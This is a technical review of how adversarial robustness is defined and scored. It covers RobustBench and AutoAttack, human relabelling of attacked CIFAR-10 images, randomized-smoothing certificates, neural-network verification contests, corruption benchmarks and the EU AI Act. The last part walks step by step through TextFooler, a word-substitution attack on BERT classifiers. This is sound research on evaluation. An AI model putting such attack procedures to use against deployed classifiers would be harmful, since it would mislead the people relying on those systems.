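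Collecting human labels throughout training would be too expensive for larger tasks. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) proposed oracle-aligned adversarial training, which uses the network's own predictions instead. They wanted robustness on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16 levels, where some attacked images begin to look like another class. Standard robust training would require the network to answer "frog" even for a frog that has started to look like a deer.

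The method starts with standard robust training at smaller budgets. Once the budget reaches 12 levels, it alternates between two kinds of attacked image. The first comes from an attack penalized for changing the image's appearance, and the network has to keep its original prediction. The second comes from an attack without this penalty, which may make the image resemble another class. For these images, the training target blends the network's predictions for the original and for a strongly attacked version, so the network can partly change its answer.

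With a large network, this raised robust accuracy at 8 levels from 56.17%, achieved by a leading earlier method, to 58.04%. At 16 levels, using attacks that usually preserve the true label, it rose from 30.87% to 35.31%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 85.3%. Addepalli and colleagues also observed that low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, which is another reason one budget may not suit every image.

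These gains show better resistance to ordinary attacks, but they don't show fewer invariance errors, because the scores still use the original labels. Addepalli and colleagues treat changes of 8 levels as imperceptible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected changes of that size more than 80% of the time, though noticing that a picture has changed is different from seeing another object in it.

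## A CIFAR-10 leaderboard score checked against people

Researchers compare robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced it in *RobustBench* (2020) because many defences had looked strong only against weak attacks. The score is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The standard attack budget is 8 brightness levels, written 8/255.

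The leaderboard uses the corrupted-instance definition, so an attack succeeds if the model's answer differs from the original image's label in the dataset. Croce and colleagues justify this by truth proximity. They took their perturbation budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same, but the scoring does not check whether it does.

### From four attacks to one score

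An image that the model mislabels before any attack has already failed. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, then works through the remaining images:

- The first attack takes many small steps that lower the probability of the correct label, and adjusts the step size as it goes.
- The second moves in the same way but tries to push the score of a wrong label above that of the correct one.
- The third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
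- The fourth uses only the model's outputs and tries random changes to square patches of the image.

Each attack runs only on the images for which every earlier attack failed. The robust accuracy is the number of images left after the last attack, divided by 10,000.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why testing a model with one attack is not enough. One attack cut the correct label's probability to 30%, but no other label rose above 20%, so the model still classified the image correctly. A different attack on the same image left the correct label at 35% but raised a wrong one to 57%, which changed the answer. The paper's own attack first lowers the correct label's probability, then concentrates the rest on a single wrong label. Against one network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, it left 58.79% of test images misclassified, compared with 57.28% for the step-adjusting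 attack that AutoAttack builds on, so a model's score can fall when only the attack changes.

In April 2026, the top-ranked model on RobustBench at 8/255 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

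Two other models have higher AutoAttack scores. MeanSparse, which is the same network with an added step that removes small fluctuations in its internal signals, scores 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust of 98 models based on that score. But an attack adapted to the added step reduces its score to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks models by the lowest score any attack has produced. The other model is a vision transformer, a different type of network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 74.97% for it. It was not on the leaderboard in April.

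### The same model under each definition

Bartoldson and colleagues' network mislabelled 632 of the 10,000 images before any attack. AutoAttack changed its answer on another 1,997, which left 7,371 survivors.

| Measure | Images counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 7,371 of 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Corrupted-instance risk | 2,629 of 10,000 | 26.29% |
| Attack success rate | 1,997 of 9,368 | 21.3% |
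| Flip rate (original-prediction risk) | 1,997 to 2,629 of 10,000 | 19.97% to 26.29% |

The flip rate is a range because AutoAttack doesn't attack images that the model already mislabels. The flip rate is 19.97% if no attack can change the model's answer on any of these 632 images, and 26.29% if an attack can change it on all of them. All the risks in the table could be higher, since a stronger attack might succeed on some of the 7,371 images that withstood AutoAttack.

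The choice of measure also affects which model ranks first. Wu and colleagues' transformer has higher robust accuracy than Bartoldson and colleagues' network, 74.97% against 73.71%, because it makes fewer mistakes before the attack (its clean accuracy is 95.76%). But the attack overturns 21.7% of the transformer's correct answers, compared with 21.3% of the other network's.

A more extreme case is a small certified network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which also supplied the certified digit classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%, which puts it 92nd on RobustBench. But an attacker overturns only 27.0% of its correct predictions. If networks were ranked by attack success rate, from lowest to highest, it would be 11th, ahead of dozens with about twice its clean accuracy.

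### What papers call adversarial accuracy

The names of these measures aren't enough to tell which one a paper has used. Mu and Lim use "adversarial accuracy" to mean the share of inputs that a model labels correctly at first and that the attack finds no way to make it mislabel. The same measure appears on the leaderboard as robust accuracy.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) uses the same term for the share of inputs on which no permitted change alters the model's answer. Its formula compares f(x) with f(x + δ), where δ is the change, and contains no labels, so this share is one minus the flip rate.

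They then divide this number by ordinary accuracy to obtain a success rate:

success rate = 1 − adversarial accuracy / accuracy.

Dividing by accuracy makes sense if the numerator counts only correct answers. Taken literally, Gerlach and colleagues' definition also counts wrong answers that stay the same under attack. For a model that is 80% accurate, a budget of zero then gives an adversarial accuracy of 100% and a success rate of −25%. They look for the budget at which the success rate is 10%. For this model, that requires an adversarial accuracy of 72%, so an attacker could change 28% of its answers. With robust accuracy in the numerator, the same 10% would mean that attacks turned right answers into wrong ones on 8% of all inputs.

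The definition of "attack success rate" also varies. Liu and colleagues calculate it over the whole test set, as their figures for the overlap between attacks show. The rate must also include images that the model mislabelled before any attack, because it exceeds 99% for a robustly trained network at a budget of 24 levels, and such a network correctly labels fewer than 99% of unaltered images. Their success rate is therefore the corrupted-instance risk.

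| Term | Used by | Value for Bartoldson and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | Mu and Lim | 73.71% |
| Adversarial accuracy | Gerlach and colleagues | 73.71% to 80.03% |
| Adversarial success rate | Gerlach and colleagues | 14.6% to 21.3% |
| Attack success rate | Liu and colleagues | 26.29% |

Bartoldson and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" in yet another sense, for how often people recognise images designed to fool the network rather than the people themselves.

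Test procedures may differ even between papers that use the same definition. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a fixed quarter of the test images and omits the third attack. Its scores are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

### What people saw in the failures

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 remained unsolved. They had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the attacked versions of the 2,629 images on which their network had failed. For each image, each labeller chose one of the ten classes and marked the choice as low or higher confidence. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

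On average, the people gave the recorded label for about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave that label, or if one person did so with higher confidence. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

They call 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, "deceptive", because the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. In one of them, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other 443 or so are "ambiguous", with no clearly visible object.

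The leaderboard's assumption therefore holds for most of the failures, because people could still recognise the original class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) go further in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, writing that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. That claim is too strong for this network, since 28% of its failures were invalid. The difference may come from which network was attacked, since Gaziv and colleagues misled people far more with robust networks than with ordinary ones.

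If people had labelled all 7,371 surviving images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%, and GPT-4's would have been 85.31%. The human figure does not measure human robustness, because an attacker who could design changes against a particular person might fool that person more often.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues had also predicted a limit of about 90% from a scaling law, a formula that relates a network's performance to its size and the amount of training data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, using the TRADES loss. With perfect generated images, their formula is

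loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but the 0.48 remains. A straight line fitted to their results converts loss into accuracy under attack, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%.

The match with the human figure is less exact than it looks. A second formula, which fitted more of their training runs, leaves a loss of 0.52, and the same conversion gives 86.8%. Both percentages are for an attack weaker than AutoAttack, and scores under it are usually about one point higher. Both are also extrapolated from networks of a single family that score below 75%, and Wu and colleagues have since reached a similar score with a different family.

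The human score also depends on which network is attacked. An attack on an ordinary network would fool it on nearly every image while leaving most of those images recognisable, so people would score much higher than 90%. The method doesn't link the human score for one network to the limit for all networks. Their agreement may be partly a coincidence, although the invalid images are a plausible reason for some limit to exist.

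Approaching the limit with these methods would be impractical anyway. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

### Why removing invalid images is not enough

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test. Their network correctly classifies 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 images under attack, so its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

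The new score is fairer, but it still compares every answer with the original label. Under the error-region definition, the network's answer on a deceptive image is correct because it matches what people see. Counting the 284 deceptive images as successes and removing only the ambiguous ones would give 7,655 correct answers out of 9,557, or 80.1%.

Even 80.1% would not be an error-region score, because under that definition the network fails on an image if any permitted change produces a mistake. AutoAttack stops at the first change that makes the network predict something other than the original label. If people also see the changed horse as a dog, another permitted change may still fool only the network.

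The 7,371 successes leave a larger gap in the evidence. AutoAttack searched these images for changes that alter the network's answer and found none, but it did not search for invariance errors like those Tramèr and colleagues produced with digits. Nobody relabelled attacked versions of these images, so the number of such errors is unknown.

The deceptive images show that such errors are possible at this budget. A future model with 100% robust accuracy would have to output "horse" for the image that people see as a dog. It would make an invariance error on each of the 284 images, so its error-region risk would be at least 2.8%. A model that gave those images the same labels as people do could score at most 97.2%.

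The human check gives only a lower limit on the error-region risk of Bartoldson and colleagues' own network. On the 1,902 valid failures, people recognised the original class and the network gave a different answer. If people judged these correctly, the network's error-region risk is at least 19.0%, and the upper limit is still 100%.

The training images can have the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues show that the weaker attack used in training made the horse look like something between a horse and a dog.

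### How far to trust the human check

All three people were on the team that built the network, and they knew the images had been attacked. The web page was titled "Guess the perturbed image!" and showed their scores as they went. They labelled the attacked versions before the clean ones, so memory may have helped them with the clean set. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people is a small sample, and published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

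The validity rule relies on GPT-4, which judged these tiny images less accurately than the people did. If a fourth person had replaced it, more images might have received the two matching labels they needed, leaving fewer than 727 invalid. On the other hand, the 90.46% estimate generously assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images they never saw.

The count of invalid images also doesn't measure how often 8 levels are enough to change a true label. AutoAttack was designed to fool a network, so any effect on people was incidental. An attack designed to change what people see, like the one Tramèr and colleagues used on digits, might succeed on more images.

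### When the label on file is wrong

People sometimes disagreed with the labels even before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If this means percentage points, people chose the CIFAR-10 label for about 89% of the 2,629 clean versions and a different label for the other 300 or so.

Some of those labels may be wrong, but other explanations are at least as likely. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, all of them were difficult for the network in some form, and people who label thousands of images make mistakes. The count of 300 is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

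The count of 727 rests on people's answers to the attacked versions alone, so it can include images whose labels people would have rejected even without the attack. If Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack in its usual form, it never altered the 632 images that the network had mislabelled from the start, so it can't have made any of them unrecognisable. Applying the same validity rule to the clean versions would separate the images that the attack made unrecognisable from those that were already doubtful.

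A wrong label affects the three definitions differently. Suppose the file lists a photograph of a dog as a cat, and a model answers "dog" under every permitted change. RobustBench counts this as a failure, although the model is right every time, and counts a model that always answers "cat" as a success. The flip rate doesn't depend on the label and is zero for both models. The first model would do better under the error-region definition, but only if someone corrected the label.

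Rare wrong labels have little effect on a single score. If one test label in 200 were wrong, correcting those 50 labels could change a model's robust accuracy by at most half a percentage point. That is small compared with the 26 points between the top-ranked network and a perfect score, but larger than the 0.38 points between the fourth and fifth models on the leaderboard.

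## Certificates, label-free tests and the standards that define robustness

RobustBench can compare a model's answers with labels because people labelled its test images in advance. A deployed model receives unlabelled inputs, so its operator can't tell whether an answer is right when the model gives it. The operator can still check whether a small change to the input would change the answer, because that requires only the model. The original-prediction definition is therefore the only one of the three that a running system can apply to its own inputs.

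### A majority vote over noisy copies

For some systems, the check can be a proof. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answers can be certified. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for the version that uses Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve).

The method starts with an ordinary classifier f and an image x. It makes many copies of x and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The classifier f labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier g gives the class with the most votes. (Strictly, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy, and the vote is an estimate of it.)

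Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top class, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. No change to x with a Euclidean length below R can alter g's answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5. If the top class gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up gets 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Within that radius, an attacker could change a thousand pixel values by about 9 brightness levels each, or every value in a typical ImageNet picture by less than one level.

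The proof rests on the fact that moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Since f could be any classifier with these vote shares, Cohen and colleagues worked out which one would lose votes fastest. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. With two classes, a move of length d leaves the top class with at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

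of the votes, where Φ converts positions back into probabilities. In the example, the top class keeps at least 91% of the votes after a move of 0.5, 63% after a move of 1, and 50% after a move of 1.16. Beyond that point the other class could win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't guarantee any larger radius.

Their program first labels 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to estimate its share. It uses a cautious lower estimate of p_A and assumes that all remaining votes go to a single rival. It returns a class and a radius, or abstains if the estimate is not above one half. The chance of returning a false certificate is at most 0.1%. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies got the top class, this caution would reduce the radius by only about 0.02.

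### Certificates for wrong answers

The program takes the classifier, the image, the noise level, the number of copies and the permitted chance of error as input, but no label. Suppose x is a photograph of a cat, and f labels 99% of the noisy copies "dog". The smoothed classifier predicts "dog" with a certified radius of 1.16, just as it would if the animal were a dog. The certificate is valid even though the photograph is a stably wrong input.

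Cohen and colleagues also describe a program that returns only a class and needs less computation. They limit its probability of giving an "incorrect answer", by which they mean one that differs from g(x), though readers could take it to mean one that differs from the true label.

A classifier that gives every image the same label gets the largest possible certificates. Its true radius is infinite, but with 100,000 noisy copies of each image and σ = 0.5, the program can't certify a radius above about 1.9.

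A certificate is still useful to an operator who suspects tampering. Suppose the system certifies its answer for an image x' within a radius of 1.16. If an attacker made x' by changing some original image by less than that, the smoothed classifier would have given the same answer to the original. The operator can therefore rule out an alteration that small as the cause of the answer, but doesn't learn whether the answer is right for either image.

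In practice, a program estimates g from a limited number of noisy copies, and it abstains when the vote is too close to call. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the prediction program abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could force an abstention by making the vote nearly even, without leaving the radius within which g is robust. A definition of robustness also has to specify whether an abstention counts as a changed answer.

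Researchers use labels again when they report results. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at r or more. Correct means matching the original image's label, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy under the corrupted-instance definition. For the 100 test images used earlier, a method that found every valid certificate would certify 68 answers, 60 of them right and 8 wrong, so the certified accuracy would be 60%.

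Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 500 ImageNet images.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to classify. These figures don't determine how many images received a certificate. At a radius of 0.5, the share could be as low as 49%, if no wrong answer was certifiable, or as high as 82%, if the classifier certified a wrong class for all of the 33% of images it didn't classify correctly. An operator who sees only certificates can measure this unreported share but not the certified accuracy.

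Certified accuracy also doesn't depend on the true label of the altered image, so the certified digit classifier could disagree with people about altered digits and still keep its guarantee.

### Which label a formal verifier uses

Formal verifiers analyse a network's calculations directly instead of taking votes. As Cohen and colleagues describe them, an exact verifier reports whether any change within a given radius makes the network's answer differ from its answer on x, while a conservative verifier either proves that no such change exists or gives no result. Both descriptions use the original-prediction definition.

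In practice, the person who sets the task chooses the reference label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a time limit and a file that defines a region of inputs and the outputs that would violate the property. For an image classifier, the file names one class, and a violation is any image in the region that the network assigns to another class. The proof works the same way whether the named class came from a person or from the network's own prediction.

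The contest's benchmarks use several kinds of reference.

| Benchmark | What the network does | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Classifies digits, house numbers and small photographs | It misclassifies no image in the region |
| MetaRoom | Recognises indoor objects as a camera moves slightly | Its answer stays the same as at the camera's starting position |
| cGAN | Generates a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimates the distance | The estimate stays close to the requested distance |
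| NN4Sys (some tasks) | Makes predictions for databases and video streaming | A larger input gives a larger output |

CORA uses true labels, so an image that the network already gets wrong fails without any attack. The MetaRoom networks are all correct at the camera's starting position, so the original-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions agree there. The NN4Sys rule compares two outputs and needs no label.

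The contest rules also use "ground truth", but for whether a property really holds, not for what an image shows. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid example. Earlier contests accepted examples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, to allow for rounding errors, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another refute it, and both count as right. In 2026, the input had to respect the limits exactly.

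Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of another 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. Verifiers can have bugs, so their certificates can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one result from α,β-CROWN that was incorrect or lacked a required example, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

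The 94% doesn't measure how robust networks are, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the tasks. For a set of vision transformers, for instance, they removed images that an attack could easily break or a simple method could easily verify.

Kaulen's results for a new benchmark are more informative. Kaulen trained networks to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy each network could have.

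| CIFAR-10 network and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 levels | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide, 2 levels | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| Standard, 8 levels | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide, 8 levels | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At a budget of 2 levels, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but it may be the more robust of the two. The verifier ran out of time on twice as many of its images.

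At 8 levels, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on RobustBench. Both scores use the original labels, but the first is a lower bound from proofs and the second is an upper bound from attacks. The networks are also very different, with clean accuracies of 57% for the certified one and 94% for the other. Mu and Lim observe that a substantial gap often remains between the two bounds, and that few models improve both.

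### One benchmark with two references

Photographs also change for reasons other than attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two tests for such changes, only one of which uses labels.

ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs, each damaged in one of 15 ways, such as snow, blur or JPEG compression, at one of five strengths. A network makes an error when its answer differs from the original photograph's label. To calculate the mean corruption error, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the network's error rate for each kind of damage by that of AlexNet, an older network, and average the results.

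ImageNet-P contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes a little at a time, for example by sliding sideways one pixel per frame. The score depends on how often the network's answer changes from one frame to the next or, for random noise, from the clean first frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich again divide by AlexNet's result, and call the average the mean flip rate. Unlike the flip rate used for attacks, it covers ordinary changes, without searching for the worst one.

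The scores can differ greatly on the same sequence. Suppose a network labels the first of 31 frames correctly, switches to a wrong answer on the second and then keeps it. It changes its answer on only one of the 30 steps between frames, or 3%, but is wrong on 30 of the 31 frames.

Lower scores are better in both columns on the right. The last row, calculated from AlexNet's published error rates, is for a network that always predicts the same class.

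| Network | Error on unaltered images | Mean corruption error (ImageNet-C) | Mean flip rate (ImageNet-P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| Always the same class | 99.9% | about 129 | 0 |

ResNet-18 beats VGG-19 on ImageNet-C but loses to it on ImageNet-P, probably because the two tests contain different changes to the pictures rather than because they use different references. VGG-19's advantage on ImageNet-P comes from pictures that slide, rotate, tilt or change size, and ImageNet-C has none of these. On the six kinds of change that appear in both tests, ResNet-18 is slightly ahead under both scores, averaging 84.3 against 86.2 for errors and 76.7 against 77.3 for flips.

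Stability training, which rewards a network for giving a noisy image the same output as the clean one, provides somewhat better evidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied it to a ResNet-50, using nine combinations of noise strength and training weight. All nine versions had a higher mean corruption error than the original network. The version with the steadiest answers lowered the mean flip rate from 58% to 57%. One would expect steadier answers but more errors from a method that rewards consistency rather than correctness, though a one-point gain is small.

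The result can even depend on which part of the output has to stay the same. Adding batch normalization, a common way to stabilise training, to VGG-19 reduced its mean corruption error from 88.9 to 81.6 and its mean flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1. But its score on another ImageNet-P measure, which tracks the order of the five most likely classes, worsened from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that batch normalization made the network less robust to small perturbations, but this is true only by the top-five measure.

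Scores based on labels have a different weakness because they mix robustness with ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but also on clean ones. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the increase in errors that the damage caused, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet, scoring 105 against 100, where lower is better.

A network can make progress on both goals at once. ResNeXt-101, which is larger than ResNet-50, had a lower mean corruption error (62.2) and a lower mean flip rate (43.2).

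### Testing without a right answer

Software testers face the same problem when they have no independent way to know what a program should output. One solution is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that must hold between several outputs. For example, the sine of an angle x equals the sine of 180° − x. A tester can run a sine program on 40° and 140° and compare the results without knowing the sine of either. If they differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong.

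ImageNet-P applies this idea to photographs. If a one-pixel shift doesn't alter what a picture shows, a flip in the model's answer means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, though it doesn't show which. This inference depends on truth proximity, and tests that reword a sentence must likewise assume that the meaning stays the same.

Agreement proves much less, because a program that returns 0 for every angle passes the first sine test. That program fails a second test, which requires the squares of the sines of x and 90° − x to add up to 1. A good set of metamorphic tests therefore includes relations that require the output to change. One example is the NN4Sys rule that a larger input must give a larger output, which a network with a constant output would fail.

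Formal verifiers are beginning to handle such relations more generally. A new version of the contest's file format, released in 2026, can express properties that involve running the same network on two inputs, which the original could not. The 2026 contest included 50 tasks, available only in the new format, on whether the outputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system are monotonic.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

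Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and migration. Its fifth paragraph, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, first requires systems to resist attempts by outsiders to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, and there it uses a different idea, describing adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

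The first phrase includes changed outputs, so a developer could cite certificates or a low flip rate as evidence. But not every changed output is a fault. The perfect fever detector correctly changes its answer at 38.1 degrees, and an attacker who causes that change has not exploited a weakness in the model.

The second phrase requires a mistake, which implies a right answer, but it is unclear from the paragraph whether that means the right answer for the original input or for the changed one. If it means the changed one, a fraudster who alters a transaction so that it steals money, without changing the detector's answer, has caused a mistake that certificates would not reveal. The word "performance" in the first phrase probably covers this case, since the detector fails to catch the theft.

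For the 100 test images used earlier, a developer could make three quite different claims.

| Reading | Evidence | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| No changed output | Certificates alone | 68% of answers are stable |
| No mistake, judged by the original label | Certificates and test labels | 60% of answers are stable and correct |
| No mistake, judged by the changed input's own label | Labels for the changed inputs too | At most 80%, and possibly 0% |

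The first claim is the easiest to make and the least informative about safety, because it includes 8 answers that are reliably wrong. The third is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a mistake, but a developer could rarely support it with data. The second is a reasonable compromise if the developer also gives evidence that changes within the budget don't alter the true label.

Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance. Their review of the technical literature refers to "unintended changes in model outputs". The word "unintended" excludes the fever detector's correct change of answer, but the phrase still doesn't cover the fraud detector, whose output stays the same. They also find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and hope their analysis will help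 those who write the technical standards and benchmarks for Article 15.

There is still time to settle the question, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), one purpose of the delay is to ensure the necessary standards are ready. A standard could require developers to report both the share of test inputs with a certificate and the certified accuracy. The difference between them, 8 points in the example, is the share of inputs for which the certificate covers a wrong prediction.

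## Reworded text whose meaning may have changed

Label-free tests depend on truth proximity. This is harder to ensure for text than for photographs because text has no equivalent of a faint change. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't guarantee truth proximity, because an attacker who may add or replace only one word can add "not".

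Rewording a text can change its correct label even if the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. A change in meaning can also leave the label as it was. For example, a positive review changed to praise the food instead of the service is still positive.

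### How a word-substitution attack decides that it has succeeded

TextFooler, an attack from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier gets the text wrong. It works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's score for the correct label changes. This ranks the words by importance, and the attack then skips common ones such as "the".
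2. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 words that people use in similar ways, and keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It tries each candidate in the sentence. A separate program rates how similar the new sentence is to the old one, and the attack drops candidates that score too low.
4. If any remaining candidate makes the model give a wrong label, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it makes the replacement that most reduces the score for the correct label, and moves on to the next word.

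Jin and colleagues define a successful attack in two ways. Their formula requires the model's answer on the altered text to differ from its answer on the original, which is the original-prediction definition. Their algorithm instead compares the new answer with the original text's correct label, which is the corrupted-instance definition. The two definitions can give different results only for texts the model already mislabels.

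The published success rates exclude texts that the model misclassified before the attack. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. Jin and colleagues report a success rate of 95.8%, which is the share of originally correct answers that the attack overturned.

Neither rule uses the correct label of the altered text. Suppose a model correctly classifies the restaurant review "The waiters are so cool" as positive. An attack replaces "cool" with "cold", and the model switches to "negative". The attack succeeds under both rules, but the review is now a complaint, so the model was right both times. If the model had kept the label "positive", the attack would have failed under both rules, even though the model would have made an invariance error, as the certified network did when it misread altered digits.

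Something similar happened in practice when TextFooler changed a critic's description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The model's prediction changed from "negative" to "positive", and a reader's judgment might well change too.

To check their altered texts, Jin and colleagues had two people label 100 film reviews and 100 pairs of sentences from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The labels of the original and altered versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. They also acknowledge a case where the right answer changes, because "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat but "a girl is running" does not.

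### Three larger human studies

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, and asked ten people per example to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. For half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original.

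They then kept TextFooler's search method but raised the required similarity for words and sentences to levels that matched people's ratings, and rejected replacements that introduced grammatical errors. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack rarely succeeded any more. The attacked model was BERT, a language model from Google, trained separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Success rate, original rules | Success rate, stricter rules |
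|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

For a model with 86% clean accuracy, the change in the MR row would raise measured robust accuracy from about 12% to 77%.

However, these results don't show that the attacks blocked by the stricter rules had changed the correct label. The rules are meant to preserve a text's whole meaning, so they can also reject changes that leave the label intact. For example, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and the model switched from "negative" to "positive". Most readers would see the same verdict in both versions, so the model probably made a real mistake, but the stricter attack failed on that review. The word-similarity rule reduced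 the success rate the most. Removing it raised success on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

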